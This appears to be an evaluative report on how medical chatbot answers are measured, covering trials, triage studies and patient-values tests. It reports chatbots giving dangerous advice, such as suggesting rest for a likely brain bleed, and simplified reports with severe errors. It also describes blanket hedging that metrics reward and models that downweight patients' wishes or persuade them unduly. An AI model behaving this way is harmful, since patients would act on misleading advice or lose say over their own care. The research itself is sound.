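An answer can also express a specific doubt, as in "Ibuprofen can harm your kidneys when you take it with lisinopril. The risk is higher if you have kidney disease or take a water tablet, and you haven't said whether you do. If either applies, don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor has approved it."

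| | B | Blanket caution | Specific doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| States well-established facts plainly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expresses doubt about something that is unknown and matters | No | No | Yes |
| Gives the reason for the doubt | No | No | Yes |
| Says how the doubt affects what to do | No | No | Yes |

Counting hedges would rank the cautious version first and the specific one last. The measures in the other four rows reverse that order. They also require more preparation, because clinicians have to decide in advance which points in each question are settled and which are open.

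*When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026) uses a similar rule to score replies to simulated patients' questions. A reply that can't yet answer a question still counts as sufficient if it explains why in terms specific to that question, but a generic deferral doesn't count. The rule measures only whether the reply deals with the question, so a reply could pass with a medically wrong reason, and a clinician would still need to check it.

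Evaluators could further reduce the reward for blanket caution by asking each question twice. In the second version, the person adds, "My kidney test last week was normal, and I take no other medicines." The answer should then no longer express doubt about kidney disease and water tablets, but it should still include the general warning about the two drugs. A model that hedges equally in both versions would earn no credit. Clinicians would need to agree only on which version calls for more doubt, not on exactly how much is right.

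## Experiments on what readers understand, trust and do

Formulas, checklists and rubrics score the text of an answer. To find out how the answer affects patients, researchers have to give different versions to different people and compare what those people understand, decide or do.

### Why researchers assign readers at random

To test whether people understand answer B, the plain-language reply about ibuprofen, better than answer A, the technical one, evaluators can have a computer randomly assign each person one answer to read and then quiz them. If people chose their own answer, those who picked the technical one would probably know more medicine to begin with. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in education, health, patience and even traits nobody measured, so any difference in quiz results that is too large to be chance must come from the answers.

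Suppose 200 people read answer A, another 200 read answer B, and all of them are asked to name one harm that ibuprofen can do to someone taking lisinopril. If 80% of B's readers and 50% of A's answer correctly, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 39.

That result would show that B works better than A, but not why. B uses shorter words, addresses the reader as "you" and names another painkiller to try. To test whether the reading grade itself matters, researchers would need a third answer with A's content in B's vocabulary. In the randomised trial by Mac and colleagues, which came close to this test, lowering the grade alone did not improve readers' knowledge.

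The choice of outcome also matters. Asking people whether they understood an answer is easy, but they may be wrong. A quiz tests understanding better, and measuring what they decide to do is closer still to what matters for the patient. The hardest outcome to observe is what people do afterwards, such as which medicine someone with back pain takes, and none of the trials below measured behavior of this kind.

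### Rewritten medical texts

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) reported the largest of these trials in *LLM-based Lossless Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension*, and the results favour simpler text. They used a language model to simplify 31 texts from six fields while losing as little content as possible. They then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read originals or simplified versions and asked them multiple-choice questions.

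People who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the questions. The gain was largest for biomedical research articles, at 14.6 points, followed by finance at 5.5, aerospace and computer science at 3.8, and law at 3.5. If all six fields counted equally in the overall figure, the other two (biology, and literature and philosophy) would have averaged a small loss, so simplifying a text may not always help.

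Participants who couldn't look back at the text while answering scored up to about 9 points lower than those who could, but simplification raised scores by about 4 points in both groups, so it did more than help people find the right line quickly. Participants also rated the simplified versions a third of a point easier on a five-point scale.

#### CT reports for people with cancer

In a German trial, 200 adults with cancer received the report of a routine CT scan, either in its standard form or in a version that Llama 3.3 70B had simplified and a radiologist had reviewed (The ASCO Post, *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports—but Errors Are Possible*, 2025). The simplified reports averaged grade 8.9 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, compared with 13.7 for the standard ones, and their median reading time was two minutes rather than seven.

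The odds of a better comprehension rating were 13 times as high with the simplified report (95% confidence interval 9 to 19). That increase would raise a 50% chance of giving at least a certain rating to about 93%. Patients also reported less mental effort and found the simplified reports more useful.

However, these were the patients' own ratings, not quiz results. The patients also knew which kind of report they had, and those who received a friendlier version may have rated it generously. Guidroz and colleagues tested comprehension with questions and found a much smaller benefit, even for biomedical texts.

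The researchers alternated patients between the two groups instead of randomising them. Staff who know that the next patient will get the simplified report can influence who that patient is, even unintentionally. This bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large effect.

More worryingly, radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. About 4% of reports seem to have had a severe factual error, and about 4% a severe omission. Patients have no way of spotting these, so someone whose simplified report wrongly says that a tumour has shrunk could read it in two minutes, find it clear and rate it highly. The researchers advise patients not to use a chatbot to simplify a report without a physician's help.

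#### Discharge letters

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (2026), measured understanding more strictly. Their participants were 48 standardised patients, people trained by medical schools to play patients. In random order, each read a hospital discharge letter about high blood pressure, diabetes or diabetic kidney disease and a version that GPT-4 had rewritten for patients.

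Physicians had listed 24 things that a patient should learn from each letter, such as a change of medicine or a warning symptom. After reading each version, participants answered open questions with the letter still in view. Two clinicians marked the answers without knowing which letter a participant had read, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.97).

| | Hospital letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
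| Points fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Points partly stated | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Points missing | 34.8% | 24.3% |
| Fully stated: medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Fully stated: follow-up arrangements | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Fully stated: facts to remember | 44.4% | 51.0% |
| Fully stated: points that need understanding | 32.4% | 40.2% |

The rewritten letters helped most with medication, where misunderstandings can quickly do harm. They helped less with preventing complications and least with lifestyle. Participants still missed about a quarter of the points with the rewritten letter in front of them.

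The comparison also overstates the advantage of GPT-4's letters. They left out five of the 72 points, and Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the analysis of both letters, even though patients can't learn something their letter doesn't mention. If the five points counted as missed for the GPT-4 letters, and participants had found them in the hospital letters at the average rate, the scores would be about 42.5% for the GPT-4 letters and 38.5% for the hospital letters. The advantage would shrink from seven percentage points to four.

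Everyone read both versions, so each person served as their own comparison, which makes a small study more informative. But participants already knew the case when they read the second letter. The analysis adjusted for order, though what they learned from the first letter could still have reduced the measured difference between the two. Standardised patients are also used to reading case descriptions, and they weren't ill, tired or frightened when they read the letters.

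All three trials tested rewritten documents. A doctor or scientist had already decided what the text should contain, and researchers could compare the new version with the original. A chatbot's answer to a question has no original to compare it with, and its content depends on what the person thought to ask. The trials are good evidence that a language model can make a difficult text, especially a biomedical one, easier to understand, but they don't show that people get what they need when they question a chatbot.

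### Using a chatbot to decide where to seek care

The Oxford-led study by Bean and colleagues tested the whole exchange between people and language models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could be relevant. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

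The scoring was lenient because naming any one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct. The control group's figure for conditions comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66–73% | Not reported |
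| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No significant difference from participants using a model |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The models were much better at naming conditions than at choosing the right level of care. Even if every participant had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, more than four in ten would have chosen the wrong level of care. Llama 3 alone chose the right level 48.8% of the time, which was not significantly better than the people who used it.

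Participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended. Those who used a model were less likely than the control group to name a serious "red flag" condition from the doctors' lists.

#### Where the information was lost

Performance on conditions first dropped when participants described the scenario to the model instead of the researchers pasting it in. The share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition fell from 95% to an average of 69%. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

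The larger loss, about 34 points, occurred between the model's replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct. Choosing at random from the suggestions would have given 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. A list of possible diagnoses doesn't help a lay reader choose unless the answer also explains which symptoms fit each one and which don't.

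In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but made an error after the person supplied more details. One model recommended part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number to the same British user. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. Others steered the conversation away from an error.

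Small differences in wording could also reverse the advice. Two people described the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the other person mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o's reply expressed sympathy, suggested a migraine or tension headache, and recommended resting in a dark, quiet room.

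Following that reply could be fatal for a patient with a bleed, but it would score well on most of the text measures. It uses everyday words, expresses sympathy, gives the reader something clear to do, and hedges its diagnosis with "might".

#### Simulated patients and newer models

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing each participant. The simulated patients did much better than people and varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their results only weakly predicted people's choice of care, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's. A developer who tested only on simulated patients would have expected about 61% of people to name a relevant condition.

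One limit of the study is that participants only imagined being ill. They had no pain or fear to distract them, but they also couldn't check how their own neck felt to answer a model's question. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024.

Newer models might well reduce the first loss by asking better questions, but their effect on the second is harder to predict. A model that is right more often would offer fewer wrong suggestions, which should help, but a reader given four possibilities in a long answer still has to pick one. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users.

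Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a much larger, later trial of a newer model. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and compared DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, the researchers also planned to compare people's answers with their unaided first guesses, answers from the model alone and doctors' answers. The first guesses are useful because they can show whether someone abandoned a correct answer after using a chatbot. The registry entries give no findings, so the evidence on people's decisions still comes mainly from studies of models from 2024.

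### How readers interpret doubt

One participant in the Oxford conversations explained their choice by saying the AI had seemed "pretty confident". A model's tone can therefore influence a decision even when that tone has little to do with the model's accuracy.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to exam questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual wording. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to its real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a model can score well on the calibration of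 its internal probabilities and still mislead readers if its wording doesn't convey those probabilities.

The phrasing of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues that used medical questions. Answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well, probably because it could mean that medicine has no settled answer, while the first phrase makes clear that the model is unsure. A first-person hedge might also encourage people to treat the model as a person with a professional opinion, as the participant who trusted its apparent confidence seems to have done.

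For the ibuprofen question, the impersonal form would be "There is some uncertainty about kidney risk," and a first-person form would be "I'm not sure this is safe for you, because you haven't said whether you have kidney disease." The second is also more specific, so an experiment that compared only these two sentences wouldn't show whether the first person or the added detail had helped.

#### What "common" means to a patient

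Readers can also take a word to mean a much higher risk than the writer intended. European guidance on medicine leaflets uses "common" for side effects that affect 1 to 10 people in 100, and most people expect a common event to happen more often than that.

In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) told patients taking statins how often a side effect occurs, using either the official word or a percentage. Constipation affects about 2.5% of people who take the drug. Patients who read that it was "common" put the risk at 34% on average, and those who read the percentage put it at 8%. Pancreatitis, a serious inflammation of the pancreas that the leaflet calls "rare", affects 0.04%. Patients put that risk at 18% on average after reading the word and 2% after reading the percentage.

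Even the patients who saw a number overestimated the risk, perhaps because they thought about their own chances rather than the average. But words such as "common" misled patients far more. An expert who checked a chatbot's answer against the official scale would mark "common" as correct, yet a patient who read it might overestimate the risk and stop taking a useful drug. An evaluator can detect this misunderstanding only by asking readers what number they have in mind.

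### Warnings that AI can be wrong

Most chatbots display a short notice that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller warnings have more effect. The study randomly assigned 500 adults in the United States to five groups. One group saw only the usual notice at the bottom of a chat window. The other four first read a series of cards about either general risks or risks specific to health. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with it. Two of these four groups also read about how language models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities.

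Everyone then viewed the same five conversations, which contained answers from GPT-5.2 and covered topics from diabetes to loneliness. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information on 11 items and answered one question about how confident they were in deciding when to use it.

| Average score out of 5 | Usual notice only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
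| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had read them would trust AI less than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 62% of the time. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, even though all the examples were about health. Explaining how the models work had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

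Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but the small difference was in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance. Participants' written comments suggest why. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said which information they would verify or how. Several had found an example convincing until the card pointed out its mistake, and knowing that such mistakes exist wouldn't help them find others.

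The effect also varied with the task. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis. The cards made no clear difference for companionship, for which every group preferred the chatbot.

#### Who responded to the cards

In the group that saw only the usual notice, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt most certain about when to use them. The cards reduced trust more among these people, which narrowed the gap in trust. After reading the cards, only people who knew language models well became more confident in their decisions, while those who dislike analytical thinking became less confident.

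These differences between groups come from exploratory analyses, and the knowledge score was based on two questions. Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten tests of this kind, so one false positive would not be surprising. The link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests, but the links between knowledge and trust (p = 0.033) and between analytical thinking and confidence (p = 0.019) would not.

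The experiment can't show whether the usual notice itself has any effect, because every participant saw that notice or something stronger. Participants who had just read several cards about AI's faults may also have reported less trust because the faults were fresh in their minds, or because they could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Zhou and colleagues measured trust only once, straight after the cards, so the effect could fade with repeated use.

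### Lower trust and better-placed trust

The drop in trust could be a success, since many people overestimate what chatbots can do, but that depends on which answers they stop trusting. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting or checking wrong ones.

The table shows how many of a hypothetical chatbot's 100 answers readers might accept with no warning, with a general warning, and with a specific cue such as "this depends on whether you have kidney disease". Of the 100 answers, 80 are right.

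| | No warning | General warning | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 48 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 19 | 12 | 6 |
| Total accepted | 95 | 60 | 78 |
| Good decisions (right accepted, wrong rejected) | 77 | 56 | 86 |

The general warning lowers trust most and leads to the fewest good decisions. Readers accept 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so the warning makes them no better at telling them apart. The specific cue lowers trust about half as much and improves their decisions.

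In this example, a general warning stops readers from accepting seven wrong answers but makes them reject 28 more right ones. It could still be worthwhile, but only if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true for a question about chest pain but probably isn't for one about hay fever. Similarly, caregivers seem to welcome disclaimers mainly on serious questions.

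Zhou and colleagues' trust scores can't show which column their cards resemble, because participants never had to decide whether to accept a correct or incorrect answer. Their question about confidence can't show this either, because someone who feels less sure about when to use a chatbot may be judging better than before. The researchers acknowledge that they measured people's certainty, not the quality of their decisions.

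#### Measuring reliance directly

Villavicencio and colleagues did include right and wrong answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them correct and four incorrect. One group saw the answers alone. The other three also saw how uncertain the model was, in one of three forms:

- a bar with a single score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning
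- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain

Participants could search the web or open links before giving their own answer.

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, when a warning should make them agree less often. Half the answers were wrong, so the extra agreement was no improvement. Readers may have assumed that the unshaded words had been checked and were correct, although the experiment doesn't establish this. The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to do fewer searches and open fewer links, so they relied on the model's own indication of its reliability instead of an outside source.

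None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions were hard, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's uncertainty scores unchanged, even when it was overconfident about a wrong answer. In those cases, the scores couldn't help readers spot the error. The three displays also used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the estimates' quality. With about 48 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest gain.

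#### Checking what a chatbot says

Readers who trust an answer too much can still catch its errors by checking another source. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. About 48% of those 63 had followed the chatbot's advice, and 19% had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

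Lower trust would explain why fewer people followed the advice, but it should also have made them check it more. Perhaps people ignored answers they distrusted instead of checking them, or perhaps they asked chatbots questions that mattered less to them. The survey covers few chatbot users and relies on their memories, so it can't show which explanation is right. It does show that evaluators shouldn't treat a low rate of following advice as a sign of careful judgement.

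Telling people what to check may work better than telling them how confident the model is. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains each concern and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people verified texts within a limited budget, using both the tool and a display of confidence cues. Compared with the confidence cues, the tool helped them verify more efficiently and direct their effort better, and they found the work less demanding. The sample was very small and the task was not about health, but the result fits comments in Zhou and colleagues' experiment from people who wanted to verify answers but didn't know where to start.

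Evaluators could test the same idea on the ibuprofen question by varying the patient as well as the answer. Half the readers would imagine having kidney disease, and the other half having had a normal kidney test last week. Within each half, evaluators would randomly assign readers to either the version of B with blanket caution or the one that names kidney disease as the reason for doubt. Everyone would then say whether they would take ibuprofen, try acetaminophen or ask a professional first.

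If 70% of patients would ask first after reading the cautious version, whether or not they have kidney disease, it has made people careful without helping them judge their own risk. If the specific version led 85% of those with kidney disease and 40% of those without it to ask first, the average would be lower, at about 63%, but the patients who asked would more often be the ones clinicians want to ask. Comparing only the averages would make the cautious version look safer, even though it is the worse answer.

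## Scenarios that test alignment with patient values

Clinicians can agree that someone with kidney disease should ask before taking ibuprofen. Other decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning more than one option is medically reasonable and the better one depends on what the patient wants. To judge advice about these decisions, evaluators need to know something about the patient as well as the illness.

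Researchers use "alignment with values" to mean three different things:

- **Matching what raters prefer.** Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, including their tone. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, point out that this tends to produce a model that reflects average preferences.
- **Respecting one patient's goals.** The model finds out what this patient wants and gives advice that fits.
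- **Default priorities.** This is the weight a model gives to longer life, comfort, autonomy or cost when nobody has told it what the patient wants.

A model's advice to accept a treatment might please most raters and suit most patients but still be wrong for the person who asked.

### Why an answer key fails

Suppose a treatment would give someone with cancer 24 months of life with side effects, while no treatment would give 18 months without them. Researchers can ask how many good months would be worth as much to this person as ten months with side effects. Someone who says nine values each month with side effects at 0.9 of a good month. The usual formula, which *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) sets out, adds up the value of every month:

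value of an option = sum of the quality of life in each month (good health = 1, death = 0)

| Value of a month with side effects | Treatment | No treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 × 0.9 = 21.6 | 18 | Accept |
| 0.6 | 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 | 18 | Decline |

The break-even point is 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75. These two patients have the same disease and prognosis, so a model can't give both of them the right advice without asking what each one values, however much medical knowledge it has. On an exam with one correct option, a model would get credit for an answer that is bad advice for one of them.

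The arithmetic shouldn't become a new answer key either, because it weights every month equally. A patient whose daughter is getting married in 20 months could reasonably accept treatment even at 0.6.

Some ethical questions suit an answer key. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) used 44 cases about patient autonomy and took the majority view of five physicians as correct. In one case, a nine-year-old needs non-urgent elbow surgery and only her teacher has come with her, so the surgeon has to get a parent's consent. Three older models agreed with the majority on 22 to 27 cases at first, and on 38 to 40 after the researchers refined the prompts. They tested the prompts on the same cases they had used to refine them, so the gain may not carry over to new ones. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) applies expert-validated scoring to about 3,600 questions from textbooks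 and published cases.

The physicians in Mugu and colleagues' study mostly agreed (kappa 0.77), so it is reasonable to treat the majority's answer as correct. If they had split three to two, one physician's vote would have decided which answer counted as correct.

### Measuring shared decision-making

A careful doctor would ask a cancer patient about side effects before advising. According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, patient and clinician share a decision by comparing reasonable options and agreeing on a plan that reflects the patient's informed preferences. Instruments for measuring shared decision-making differ in whose viewpoint they take, according to *Comparison of audio vs. audio + video*.

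| Instrument | Who fills it in | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| OPTION-5 | A trained observer | The clinician's effort on five tasks |
| CollaboRATE | The patient | Effort to explain, listen and include what matters to the patient |
| Decisional Conflict Scale | The patient | How unsure the patient feels about the decision |
| SDM-Q-Doc | The clinician | The clinician's own view of the process |

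The five tasks in OPTION-5 are to make clear that there is a choice, help the patient become informed, explain the risks and benefits of each option, find out the patient's preferences, and use them in the decision. According to *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide*, observers score each task from 0 (no effort) to 4 (exemplary effort) and rescale the total to a maximum of 100.

The baseline set by human clinicians is low. *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents* reports a mean score of 19.1 out of 100 across 98 consultations. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time.

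An observer might give answer B, the plain-language reply about ibuprofen, one point for mentioning another painkiller and one or two for explaining risks. That total rescales to 10 to 15 out of 100, not far below the residents' scores. But B is a single message, so it could at most ask about preferences; it could not learn and use them. OPTION-5 makes sense for a chatbot only if observers score the whole conversation.

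In CollaboRATE, which Barr, Thompson and colleagues (2014) tested in *The Psychometric Properties of CollaboRATE*, patients answer three questions about how much effort someone made to help them understand their health issue, to listen to what matters most to them, and to include it in choosing what to do next. *Real world telehealth delivery of an evidence based self-management education program* reports that average scores rose from 46.0 for consultations with no core element of shared decision-making to 85.8 for those with three. A score in the forties can therefore mean that no shared decision-making took place. The word "effort" also doesn't suit a program that writes an answer in seconds. Evaluators could ask how well the chatbot did these things instead, but they would have to validate the new wording with people facing real decisions.

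The Decisional Conflict Scale could reward a chatbot for confidently pushing treatment, because the patient who values a month at 0.6 might then feel sure of a choice that doesn't suit them. OPTION-5 doesn't check whether the final advice fits the patient either, since even its last item scores effort. Evaluators would need to add a paired test in which the same model talks to the 0.9 patient and the 0.6 patient and has to advise them differently.

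Little research has tested alignment with patient values. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a scoping review of health communication, found only five studies on shared decision-making.

### Consistent models and divided doctors

Most recent studies instead give models written dilemmas. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft cases, each with two medically reasonable options. Physicians reviewed 110 of them and kept 50. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or discharge them. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once.

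The physicians split 17 to 8 or more evenly in about half the cases. In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

This doesn't show that the models are more rigid than an individual doctor, because each physician answered only once and might also repeat the same answer if given the same case ten times. The difference matters at scale because everyone who relies on one chatbot may get the same view, while patients who see different doctors get different views and can ask for a second opinion.

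The researchers also reworded the value-related sentences in each case. This changed fewer than 9% of three models' decisions, compared with 3% when they repeated the original. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%, so the models evidently responded to more than surface wording. More than three-quarters of their recommendations still stayed the same, though in some of those cases other facts may have justified the same choice.

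*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 short dilemmas that deliberately had no answer key. Each model approved or rejected a proposed action three times per case. Individual models gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases, but pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average (kappa 0.55 across all five). Llama 3 8B, a small and old model, approved 17% of the actions, while the other four approved 39% to 44%.

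A model's stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether it would change its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the highest median confidence (0.95) and changed its answer in 10% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the lowest (0.75) and never changed its answer. Only 20 of the 60 dilemmas concerned clinical practice, which limits what the results show about advice to patients.

### Estimating default priorities

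Chandak and colleagues worked backwards from choices to priorities. They labelled each option according to whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or is neutral towards (0) four principles of medical ethics:

- autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes)
- beneficence (acting in the patient's interest)
- nonmaleficence (avoiding harm)
- justice (balancing the patient's interests fairly with other people's)

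They then found the weights that best explained each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁ × autonomy difference + w₂ × beneficence difference + w₃ × nonmaleficence difference + w₄ × justice difference

If option 1 promotes autonomy and option 2 violates it, the autonomy difference is 1 − (−1) = 2. A decision-maker who keeps choosing options that score higher on autonomy, however those options score on the other principles, gets a large autonomy weight. A final step converts the four weights into percentages that add up to 100%.

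Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of most individual physicians. Autonomy's share was only 6.1% to 12.8% for the other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro). Every case stated what the patient or their representative wanted, so those wishes seem to have had little influence on these four models' choices.

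The exact shares are less reliable than the comparison with doctors. When other physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the panel. The panel consisted of volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and included no patients. OpenAI funded part of the research.

#### Fairness and who decides

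Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) found a different order of priorities in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, where they gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, such as whether to fund a very expensive therapy. When justice was at stake, models chose the option that favoured it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than for any other principle. These choices mostly favoured distributing resources equally over prioritising the sickest.

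However, in 91% of the GPT models' responses to justice dilemmas with an identifiable decision-maker, that decision-maker was a committee, whose job is to allocate resources. The results therefore can't show whether the models would favour justice as strongly when advising a patient.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the GPT models' odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. They interpret the individual as the patient, but their coding rules for this category list clinicians such as surgeons. The committee and individual cases also described different situations, so changing only the decision-maker in each case would give a cleaner test.

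### Whether stated preferences change the advice

A model's default recommendation matters less if the model abandons it when the patient states a different preference. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested this with four models, using a cancer case and a heart disease case. Each case had one version with no stated preference and 12 versions that each stated a different one, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

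| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a preference | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's preference every time. A grader who checked only for acknowledgement would therefore give all four models full marks, even though Gemini's advice changed in the expected direction in fewer than two-thirds of the relevant trials.

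The small average changes are harder to interpret. Some preferences, such as wanting to make one's own decisions, don't imply more or less aggressive treatment, and they produced the smallest changes. A model that starts at 2.0 can move only one point towards conservative care. The models also produced the ratings themselves, so a recommendation could have changed without its rating changing, or the reverse. Clinicians who didn't know the stated preference could rate the recommendations instead.

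Basu also tried six prompts to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Asking it to first list the patient's values slightly reduced the average change. Asking it to score each option against those values raised the share of changes in the expected direction from four in eight to five in eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

#### Labels for default values

One response is to tell users a model's defaults. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, to label clinical AI tools with the values built into them. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains that a label could show how closely a model's choices match those of most patients and of most insurers. In *The Human Values Project* (2025), Kohane proposes collecting clinical decisions across many settings, which could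 supply the data for this comparison. A single label might mislead, though, because a model's defaults can differ between cases. GPT-5.2's starting point was 4.0 in Basu's heart case and 3.0 in the cancer case.

### Plural values

Shetty and colleagues built VITAL to test whether models can handle many different health values rather than an average of them. It contains 13,601 situations, such as refusing vaccination, and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. VITAL uses three standards from earlier research, and these standards would require different answers in the cancer example.

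| Standard | Aim | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Cover the range of reasonable views | Explain why some people accept treatment and others decline |
| Steerable | Answer from a stated value | Advise declining if the patient puts comfort first |
| Distributional | Match how views divide in a population | Recommend treatment 60% of the time if 60% of people would accept it |

The distributional standard is a poor target for individual advice. If 60% of patients would be better off accepting treatment, a model that randomly recommended it 60% of the time would be right for 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of patients. Always recommending treatment would be right for 60%, and asking each patient could do better than either.

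The eight models that Shetty and colleagues tested are now old. On the Overton standard, the best result covered 41% of the values listed for each situation, and telling models to include diverse views worked better than combining several specialised models. In Chandak and colleagues' study, newer models mentioned about 86% of the relevant principles. But that study used four broad principles, while VITAL lists about seven specific values per situation, so the higher figure may not reflect progress.

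*VISPA* (2026) and *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) test newer methods on VITAL and use the same kind of automatic coverage score. Basu's results show that mentioning a value is much easier than adjusting advice to it.

### When the patient's values are unclear or disputed

#### Preferences that form during the conversation

Few people have weighed six months of life against constant nausea, so they won't arrive with a figure like 0.9. They work out what they want while talking, and the model can influence what they decide. An experiment cited by Zohny, Allen and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better than human debaters at changing people's minds, especially when it had personal information about them. Preferences can also change later. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

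Evaluators could look for undue influence by randomizing which option the model describes first. If more people chose treatment when it came first, even though the facts were the same, the order would have shaped their preference.

#### Guesses from demographics

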